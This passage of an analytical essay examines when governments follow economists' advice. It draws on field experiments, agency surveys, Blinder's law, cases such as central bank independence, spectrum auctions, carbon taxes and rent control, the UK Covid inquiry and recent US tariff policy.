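None of these experiments tested national ministers. The Brazilian mayors come closest in some ways, since voters elect them directly and they control their own budgets. But their municipalities averaged about 21,000 people, and a reminder letter costs little and offends almost nobody. A finance minister who wants to cut a tariff has to persuade colleagues, a legislature and the industries that will lose. Hjort and colleagues warn that changing beliefs may not change policies as readily when those policies are expensive or politically sensitive. The 10-point effect they found is probably too high an estimate for most of what economists recommend to ministers.

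The evidence on how officials read research applies more directly to ministers. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often lack time to read studies and rely on briefings from people like those at the workshops. If those people are too sure of their estimates, they will brief ministers with too much certainty. Unlike most small-town mayors, a minister may also have several advisers who check one another's work.

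Staff in American cities said they needed someone senior to make adoption a priority. A minister can do that, so ministers may do better than city officials in this respect. But ministers have limited attention, and staff still have to set up whatever is new.

The volunteers in these experiments were probably more interested in evidence than their colleagues, since they had come to workshops about measuring the effects of programmes or given up a conference break to answer questions about research. Ministers who never attend such events may be less willing to change their minds.

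### What agency economists say

Economists who work in national agencies see decisions that experiments have not studied. In *The Role of Economists in the Federal Regulatory Process* (Williams, 2008), 12 senior economists at American regulatory agencies rated their influence on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average rating was 5.3, and they thought it should be about 8. The only one who was satisfied had given a rating of 10. Since 1981, presidents have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules, but decision-makers can give the analysis as much or as little weight as they like.

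Some of the economists said that managers wanted their work only to put "a nice neat packaging" on a decision, or to keep the White House budget office away. The economists were about evenly split on whether managers were prejudiced against economics. Several blamed incentives, saying that agencies reward people for issuing rules but not for finding that eight out of ten proposals aren't needed. Economists were also at a disadvantage because there were so few of them. The Food and Drug Administration had about 20 among 10,000 employees.

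Williams, who worked at that agency for 27 years, describes a rule on seafood safety whose costs were about ten times its benefits. By this account, the agency wanted the rule so that Congress wouldn't hand its seafood programme to the Department of Agriculture. It pressed its chief economist to change the estimates, with the economist's job at stake, and the White House told sceptical budget officials to back off. In this case the decision shaped the analysis, so the analysis shouldn't be counted as a sign of economists' influence.

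The twelve economists were not a random sample, so they can't be taken to represent the profession. Williams also wrote for the Mercatus Center, which is generally sceptical of regulation. And people are poor judges of their own influence, since they don't know what their agency would have done without them.

Economists elsewhere in government describe the job differently. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws on interviews with 50 officials at four American agencies, including the Congressional Budget Office and the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service. The economists at those two agencies said they analyse the options and never recommend one. One described telling Congress how a policy would work and adding, "then the choice is yours". They didn't object to politicians ignoring a report, only to interference with it.

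They may be more detached than the regulators, or their jobs may make it easier to sound detached. Their agencies exist to publish analysis, so their work is complete even if nobody follows it. The article's author avoided agencies with a strong mission, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, and thinks economists there are as likely as anyone else to be influenced by that mission. Most of Williams's economists worked at such agencies, where colleagues had often settled on a rule before the economists had worked out its cost.

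## When governments follow economic advice and when they do not

Governments have put economists in charge of interest rates and sold radio frequencies through auctions that economists designed. But on tariffs and rent control, where economists agree at least as strongly, politicians often do the opposite of what they recommend. Economists also rarely change a rule if they become involved after an agency has settled on it.

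### Three routes to influence

In *Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014), the sociologists Hirschman and Berman described three ways economists affect policy. Economists have professional authority, so a minister may take a professor's advice because of the field's prestige. They hold positions inside government, such as seats on central bank committees. They also supply measures, methods and ways of thinking that officials use even when no economist is involved.

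Economists also influence governments by shaping how officials talk about policy, which is easy to miss. In *The influence of economists on public policy*, a short article for Oxford University Press, Hirschman and Berman point out that politicians a century ago discussed economic issues but never "the economy". Politicians began to use the term after statisticians developed national accounts in the mid-20th century, and a fall in GDP can now damage a government. Officials also now describe schooling as an investment in human capital.

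Hirschman and Berman think direct advice has the most influence in two situations, neither of which depends on whether the economists are right. In one, people already regard the decision as technical, like judging which drugs are safe. In the other, nobody has yet worked out a solution, as in a financial crisis or the first weeks of an administration. Otherwise, politicians mostly listen to advice that supports what they already want to do, and think tanks have made such advice easier to find.

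Berman developed the argument about ways of thinking in *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022). In the 1960s, economists from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, brought methods for comparing the costs and results of programmes to the Pentagon and then to domestic agencies. Other economists changed how lawyers thought about monopoly. Policy schools and law schools taught this style of reasoning to people who never became economists, so its influence outlasted any single recommendation. Berman thinks it held back Democrats in particular, because they stopped arguing from rights and equality and began asking whether a programme was efficient. Republicans used the same reasoning only when it suited them.

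The choice of discount rate can affect a climate rule more than anything an economist tells Congress. American regulators use the rate to convert future benefits into today's money before comparing them with costs. At an annual rate of r, a benefit of $100 that arrives in 50 years counts as 100/(1 + r)⁵⁰ dollars. White House guidance from 2003 used rates of 3 and 7 per cent, which make that benefit worth about $23 or $3. The Biden administration cut the rate to 2 per cent in 2023, raising the value to about $37, and Trump restored the old guidance in 2025. Both administrations kept the calculation, though they disagreed about the rate.

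Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, replied in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that Berman overrates economists' power. Democrats often failed to pass ambitious programmes simply because they lacked the votes. Cost-benefit analysis can also support programmes that help the poor. Hilary Hoynes and colleagues found that children whose families could get food stamps grew up healthier, which makes food stamps look like a good investment as well as a way to help poor families.

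It is hard to tell from Berman's history whether economists' ideas changed policy, because economic reasoning spread through Washington while trade unions were shrinking and voters were moving to the right. The economics course for federal judges is better evidence that economists' ideas can change decisions, but it doesn't show that those ideas changed what Congress did.

### Blinder's law

Alan Blinder, who later advised President Clinton and became vice chair of the Federal Reserve, was gloomier. In *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts* (1987), he wrote that economists have less influence on policy the more they know about a subject and the more they agree on it. He called this the "Murphy's Law" of economic policy.

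Three decades later, in *Advice and Dissent*, Blinder explained why with an old joke that politicians use economists as a drunk uses a lamp-post, for support and not for illumination. There are enough economists that a politician can find one to defend almost anything. Economists also tend to recommend accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, which is unattractive to a politician facing an election in two years.

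Organised groups make governments less likely to follow economic advice. Suppose a tariff costs 130 million households $5 a year each and gives 5,000 owners and workers an extra $100,000 each. Households lose $650 million in total and the industry gains $500 million, so the country is $150 million worse off. But people in the industry are much more likely to write to a senator about $100,000 than households are about $5.

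### Advice that governments took

Central bank independence is one of the profession's great successes. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even a well-meaning government would produce too much inflation, and Robert Barro and David Gordon later gave a simpler version. Suppose that inflation raises employment for a while, but only if it is higher than people expected when they agreed their wages. The government then tries to make this loss as small as possible:

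½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is how much the government values the extra employment. Once wages are fixed, the government's best choice is π = b. But workers and firms can see that coming, so they expect inflation of b, and the country gets that inflation without the extra jobs. Promising zero inflation doesn't help, because everyone knows the government will be tempted to break its promise.

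Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 solution was to appoint a central banker who cares less about employment than the government does. If b, the weight placed on employment, is 4 for the government and 1 for the banker, inflation falls from 4 to 1 per cent and average employment stays the same.

New Zealand made its central bank independent in 1989. In Britain, Gordon Brown gave the Bank of England control of interest rates five days after Labour won the 1997 election. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers had found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew no more slowly. Adam Posen objected that a country strongly opposed to inflation may choose both an independent bank and low inflation, so independence may do less to lower inflation than the finding suggests.

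Brown also had political reasons, since investors feared that a Labour government would let prices rise. Following economists' advice let the party give up a decision that was losing it trust. The government still set the inflation target, which was the most political part, and left the Bank to work out how to meet it.

The United States took much longer to adopt spectrum auctions. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase told the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, that it should sell radio frequencies instead of giving them away. A commissioner asked whether this was a joke. The commission continued to award licences by comparing applicants at hearings, then in the 1980s switched to lotteries for mobile phone licences. A group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a phone company for $41 million.

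Congress approved auctions of radio spectrum licences in 1993, when it wanted money to reduce the deficit, but the Federal Communications Commission didn't know how to sell licences whose values depended on each other. A licence for one city is worth more to a company that also wins the next city, so selling the licences one at a time forces companies to guess which ones they will win later. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, who were working for phone companies, proposed selling them all at once over many rounds. Bidding stays open on every licence until nobody wants to raise a bid on any of them, so a company that finds one licence too expensive can switch to another. Companies also have to keep bidding to stay in, which stops them from waiting to see what others do. The first big sale of mobile phone licences raised more than $7 billion.

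Coase's argument for auctioning radio frequencies was as good in 1959 as in 1993, when Congress authorized the auctions. By then Congress needed the money, and the lotteries used to award licenses had become embarrassing. Established broadcasters kept their free frequencies, so the new policy took nothing from the companies best placed to fight it.

### Agreement that did not carry the day

In January 2019 more than 3,500 American economists, including 28 Nobel laureates and four former heads of the Federal Reserve, signed a statement calling for a carbon tax, with the revenue returned to citizens in equal payments. Congress has never passed such a tax, and when Democrats acted on climate change in 2022 they mostly subsidised clean energy. Voters in Washington State, a fairly liberal state, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a similar fee in 2018.

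Canada had a carbon charge on fuel with regular rebates to households, close to the design economists recommended. The parliamentary budget officer calculated that most households got back more than they paid directly. Yet Mark Carney, an economist who had run two central banks, ended the consumer charge as soon as he became prime minister in 2025, while keeping carbon pricing for large industrial emitters. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues had found that many Canadians underestimated their rebates, and that telling them the true amount didn't increase their support for the policy.

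Economists have had more success with carbon prices that voters don't see. The European Union has made power stations and factories buy and trade permits since 2005. This raises electricity bills, but nobody sees the carbon price on a sign at the petrol station. (Sweden has taxed carbon openly since 1991, so visible taxes can survive.)

The Chicago panel overwhelmingly doubted that rent control had helped, and research on San Francisco supports their view. In 1994 the city's voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared these with similar buildings that were exempt because they were slightly newer. Tenants in the controlled buildings were more likely to stay in their homes. But the landlords converted or redeveloped many of the buildings, which cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 per cent. The researchers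 estimated that this raised rents across the city by about 5 per cent.

A tenant who already has a rent-controlled flat can support rent control while understanding its effects. Many of the people who will pay more haven't moved to the city yet, so they can't vote there. Oregon and California both limited rent increases statewide in 2019, and Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York after promising to freeze the rent on about a million flats. But voters don't always reject the economists' view. Californians have voted down broader rent control three times since 2018.

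More than 1,000 economists urged President Hoover in 1930 to veto the Smoot-Hawley bill, which raised tariffs on thousands of products, but he signed it. In 1934, Congress let the president negotiate lower tariffs in exchange for cuts by other countries. This gave American exporters a reason to lobby for freer trade, and tariffs fell for most of the next eighty years. Presidents still protected favoured industries, as Reagan did with cars and George W. Bush with steel. Congress later gave presidents powers to raise tariffs as well, and Trump used them. Delegating a decision therefore promotes economists' advice only while the person deciding agrees with it.

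Blinder's law fits rent control, recent tariffs and the lack of an American carbon tax, but not spectrum auctions or central bank independence, where governments adopted ideas that most economists supported. The law also has a selection problem, because people stop arguing about economists' advice once a government takes it and it works. A list of current disputes therefore contains mostly advice that politicians rejected. No politician campaigns, for example, to bring back lotteries for spectrum licences or the federal board that regulated air fares until Congress deregulated airlines in 1978.

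In these five cases, whether economists agree seems to matter less than whether a large or well-organised group expects to pay. Five famous cases can't establish a rule, but this pattern explains the long wait for auctions and Canada's reversal, while Blinder's law explains neither.

### What voters make of economists

Politicians would find it easier to follow economists' advice if voters trusted economists more. For *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* (2024), Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens asked 2,780 Americans to rate four randomly chosen kinds of scientist on seven-point scales. Participants also imagined having to solve a pressing national problem and divided 100 points of influence among a type of scientist, politicians, citizens, family and others.

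| Occupation | Trust | Competence | Morality | Influence points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine biologist | 5.54 | 6.21 | 5.88 | 24.8 |
| Epidemiologist | 5.34 | 6.12 | 5.59 | 33.6 |
| Physicist | 5.33 | 6.34 | 5.45 | 28.6 |
| Climatologist | 5.04 | 5.77 | 5.44 | 28.3 |
| Sociologist | 4.67 | 5.54 | 5.40 | 25.1 |
| Economist | 4.28 | 5.70 | 4.68 | 24.1 |
| Political scientist | 3.71 | 5.26 | 4.30 | 18.4 |

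Only political scientists earned less trust than economists. People rated economists as slightly more competent than sociologists but much less moral, and as the least warm of the 45 occupations rated. This suggests people doubt economists' motives more than their knowledge.

Economists did better on influence. They received 24.1 points, close to the average of 25.5 for all scientists and higher than the scores of 17 other occupations. Politicians received 7.5. But the question didn't specify the national problem, and people might give economists more influence over inflation than over an epidemic. An experiment in *Public perception of scientists* (2023) also found that people considered natural scientists more trustworthy than economists, by 3 to 11 percentage points depending on the measure.

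Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024), in *I know best*, tested whether people would follow economists who had no reason to mislead them. In November 2020 they asked 3,000 Americans whether unemployment and inflation would rise or fall that month, with a chance of winning $10 for a correct answer. Some participants could choose in advance to switch their answer if at least 90 per cent of a group of economists disagreed with them. The economists worked at places such as the Federal Reserve, but they were answering for themselves, with the same reward.

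Only 24 per cent of participants chose to follow the economists on unemployment and 34 per cent on inflation. About 15 per cent would follow other participants of a similar age. People who weren't confident in their own answers were also reluctant to switch. On unemployment, 40 per cent of young, educated, Democratic-leaning participants would follow the economists, compared with 12 per cent of older, less educated, Republican-leaning ones.

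Refusing to switch makes sense only for someone who is very sure of their own answer or thinks economists know almost nothing. Suppose ten economists make unrelated errors and each is right just 55 per cent of the time. If nine give one answer and one gives the other, the odds favour the nine by (0.55/0.45)⁸, or about 5 to 1. Someone who began 80 per cent sure of the opposite answer (odds of 4 to 1) should therefore switch. But the money at stake was small, and some participants may have stuck with their first answer out of habit.

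Policy questions usually involve values, while predicting next month's unemployment does not. In 2013 Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales put some of the Chicago panel's questions to ordinary Americans and found that their answers differed from the economists' by 35 percentage points on average. The gap was largest where economists agreed most, which fits Blinder's law. Telling people what the economists thought did little to change their answers.

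Sapienza and Zingales suggest that people don't accept the assumptions economists leave unstated. An economist who says that free trade makes a country better off may be assuming that the government could compensate those who lose. A factory worker who has never seen such compensation can reasonably disagree. In that case, telling voters that 95 per cent of economists agree won't persuade them, because voters and economists are answering slightly different questions.

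### Scientists and economists in the British pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, British ministers had to weigh scientific and economic advice against each other every few weeks. Scientific advice came mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee the government assembles in a crisis, and economic advice came mainly from the Treasury. According to a Treasury statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Chancellor provided economic analysis, which the prime minister and Cabinet considered together with SAGE's minutes and reports.

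| | Scientific advice | Economic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | SAGE, chaired by the chief scientific adviser | The Treasury, through the Chancellor |
| Outside experts | More than 350 scientists took part | Informal talks with academics, which became rarer |
| Publication | SAGE papers from 29 May 2020 | Almost none of the Treasury's own analysis |
| Power | Advice only | A ministry that controls spending |

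Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Covid Inquiry's report on political decision-making, found that SAGE had worked well under great pressure over 105 meetings. But its members made one serious mistake early on by not modelling a lockdown until mid-March 2020. Ministers hadn't told them what the government was trying to achieve, and they assumed that it would never accept a lockdown. The Inquiry's summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), reported little evidence that substantive economic modelling had reached decision-makers in any of the four nations, and called the economic advice "much more opaque" than the scientific advice.

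In summer 2020 the Treasury combined a model of how infections spread with one of the wider economy, according to a document it gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. This made sense because frightened people avoid restaurants even when the law lets them go, so the cost of a lockdown is only the damage that voluntary caution wouldn't have caused anyway. But the Institute for Government (2023), a think tank that interviewed officials and experts, found that the results played no major part in advice to ministers. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that the Treasury had "no estimated cost of a lockdown" and that there had been no way to work one out going into the pandemic (The Independent, *Treasury had no estimated cost of lockdown, says former chief economic adviser*).

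The Treasury's secrecy annoyed the scientists. In October 2021 Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote privately of the Treasury's predictions, "No evidence, no transparency, pure dogma and wrong throughout." The Independent reported that he later told the Inquiry he had probably written this late at night in frustration, but that he stood by the complaint about transparency. Lombardelli answered that the Treasury had shared its work with other economic institutions. According to Civil Service World's *Science adviser sounded alarm over Treasury modelling, Covid Inquiry told*, she argued that Britain had an established system for economic analysis, whereas SAGE meets only in emergencies.

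Senior Treasury officials also vetoed a proposal for an economic and social version of SAGE. The Independent reported that the Institute for Government traced this caution partly to the 2016 referendum, when Brexit supporters dismissed the Treasury's forecasts as "project fear". If so, the Treasury responded to criticism of its forecasts by publishing fewer of them. This protected it from embarrassment, but outsiders could not check whether its forecasts were improving.

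The Treasury still had influence despite its secrecy. In August 2020 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, subsidised restaurant meals through the Eat Out to Help Out scheme. openDemocracy reports that nobody had consulted SAGE, Vallance or the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. According to the BBC, Whitty called the scheme "eat out to help out the virus". Sunak has argued that it saved jobs and did not cause the second wave of infections.

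In Hirschman and Berman's terms, the scientists' influence came from professional authority and the Treasury's from its institutional position. The Treasury's power did not mean that economists in general had influence. The Institute for Government found that the government used outside economists and social scientists far less than epidemiologists. It also found that the Treasury had been too optimistic in the summer and autumn of 2020, but could not tell whether the optimism came from ministers or officials. By autumn, departments were sharing analysis selectively to support their own side. Decisions improved at the end of the year, when a new Cabinet Office team began giving ministers a single account of the evidence.

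Ministers said so often that they were "following the science" that people thought SAGE was making the decisions. The Inquiry suspects that this contributed to the threats and abuse some scientists received. The phrase may not have helped ministers politically either. *‘Follow the science’* reports an experiment in Britain and America in which people trusted a politician who relied only on scientific evidence less than one who also considered the needs of business.

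The Inquiry recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice during a national emergency. In its reply, the UK Government (2026) promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable but made no equally specific commitment about economic advice. It also said the government of the day would have to judge the risks of publishing.

### Economists in Washington since 2021

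Economists' high standing in Washington was fairly recent. Greg Rosalsky of NPR, in *Have economists gone out of fashion in Washington?* (2024), writes that President Truman was slow to appoint anyone to the new Council of Economic Advisers and preferred to listen to businessmen and lawyers. Between the mid-1950s and the late 1970s, the number of government economists roughly tripled, to more than 6,000. No economist led the Federal Reserve until 1970.

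By 2024 lawyers were replacing economists as advisers. Several of Kamala Harris's main economic advisers were lawyers, and both presidential candidates supported policies that most economists dislike. In *Why America gave up on economists* (Vox, 2025), Andrew Prokop argues that both parties have lost interest in the profession. President Biden ignored warnings about inflation, Trump dismissed arguments against tariffs, and rising Democrats now want price controls.

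The charge that Biden ignored economists is only partly fair. Larry Summers and a few others warned in 2021 that the stimulus was too large, but many economists expected inflation to be temporary. Biden could have listened to them and still passed too large a stimulus. Some of his top officials were also economists, including Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen.

Trump's tariffs are a clearer example, and the administration had economists to defend them. Stephen Miran and Peter Navarro both have doctorates in economics from Harvard. In April 2025 the White House published a formula for the tariff on each country:

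tariff = (imports − exports)/(ε × φ × imports)

Here ε is how strongly imports respond to their price, and φ is how much of a tariff importers pay. The administration set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, so their product is 1 and the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum of 10 per cent. A country that sold America $100 billion of goods and bought $60 billion would face a tariff of 20 per cent.

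The administration cited research by Brent Neiman and colleagues to support its value for φ. Neiman replied that their work implied a value of about 0.95, which would have cut the calculated tariff to roughly 5 per cent. This is an example of Blinder's point that politicians use economics to support their decisions rather than to inform them.

Evidence of economists' influence on the US government in late 2026 is mixed. *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (Halaschak, 2026) reports that in July the Federal Reserve under Kevin Warsh filled its new task forces with academics and company bosses. In November Semafor reported that Kevin Hassett, the economist who runs the White House's National Economic Council, would soon leave, and that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, might take the job in addition to his own. Hassett denied the report, according to Political Wire's *Kevin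 Hassett Expected to Depart White House* (2026). Even if he left, his departure would be weak evidence of economists' standing, since the president raised tariffs while he was there.

### Why economists lost ground

Economists often blame their own mistakes when governments ignore their advice. In *Reclaiming a Policy Role for Economists* (2025), Karen Dynan, the US Treasury's chief economist from 2014 to 2017, lists the slow recognition of the housing bubble before 2008 and the belief that inflation would fade by itself after the pandemic. She wants colleagues to admit such errors openly. But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because the worst failure came in 2008 and the next president, Obama, relied heavily on economists. Politicians have also rejected economists' advice on tariffs, even though economists correctly predicted that Americans would pay for them.

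The harm trade did to some workers fits the timing better. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that places competing with Chinese imports lost factory jobs after the 1990s, and that most of the workers didn't find equally good work elsewhere. Economists already knew that trade hurts some people, but many assumed those people would move or retrain. Dynan points out that housing costs and family ties kept them from moving. The journalist Binyamin Appelbaum blames free-market economists more broadly for forty years of widening inequality. Allison Schrager, an economist and columnist, doubts that the profession had so much power, and counts low inflation and decent growth among its achievements.

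This explanation works well for tariffs but less well for price controls, which became popular again after prices jumped in 2021 and 2022. It also doesn't explain why politicians chose tariffs when many economists had recommended compensating the workers who had lost their jobs.

Party politics helps explain the decline. Trump believed in tariffs long before he ran for president, and his victory in 2016 ended free-market Republicans' control of their party. Democratic leaders made room for progressives who thought that Clinton and Obama had trusted markets too much. Greg Mankiw, who advised George W. Bush, told Prokop that he attributes the decline to populism on both left and right. But populism is partly what needs explaining, since voters in both parties became receptive to it at about the same time. Lost factory jobs are a plausible part of the reason.

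Economists and voters may also want different things. Furman complained to Prokop that Biden and Trump both rejected an approach that "thinks seriously about tradeoffs". But a voter may have considered the tradeoff and chosen differently. Someone willing to pay $200 more for a washing machine to keep a factory open in Ohio isn't making an error that a better forecast could correct, whereas someone who supports a tariff because they think foreigners will pay for it is. Surveys that measure only support for tariffs can't distinguish between these voters.
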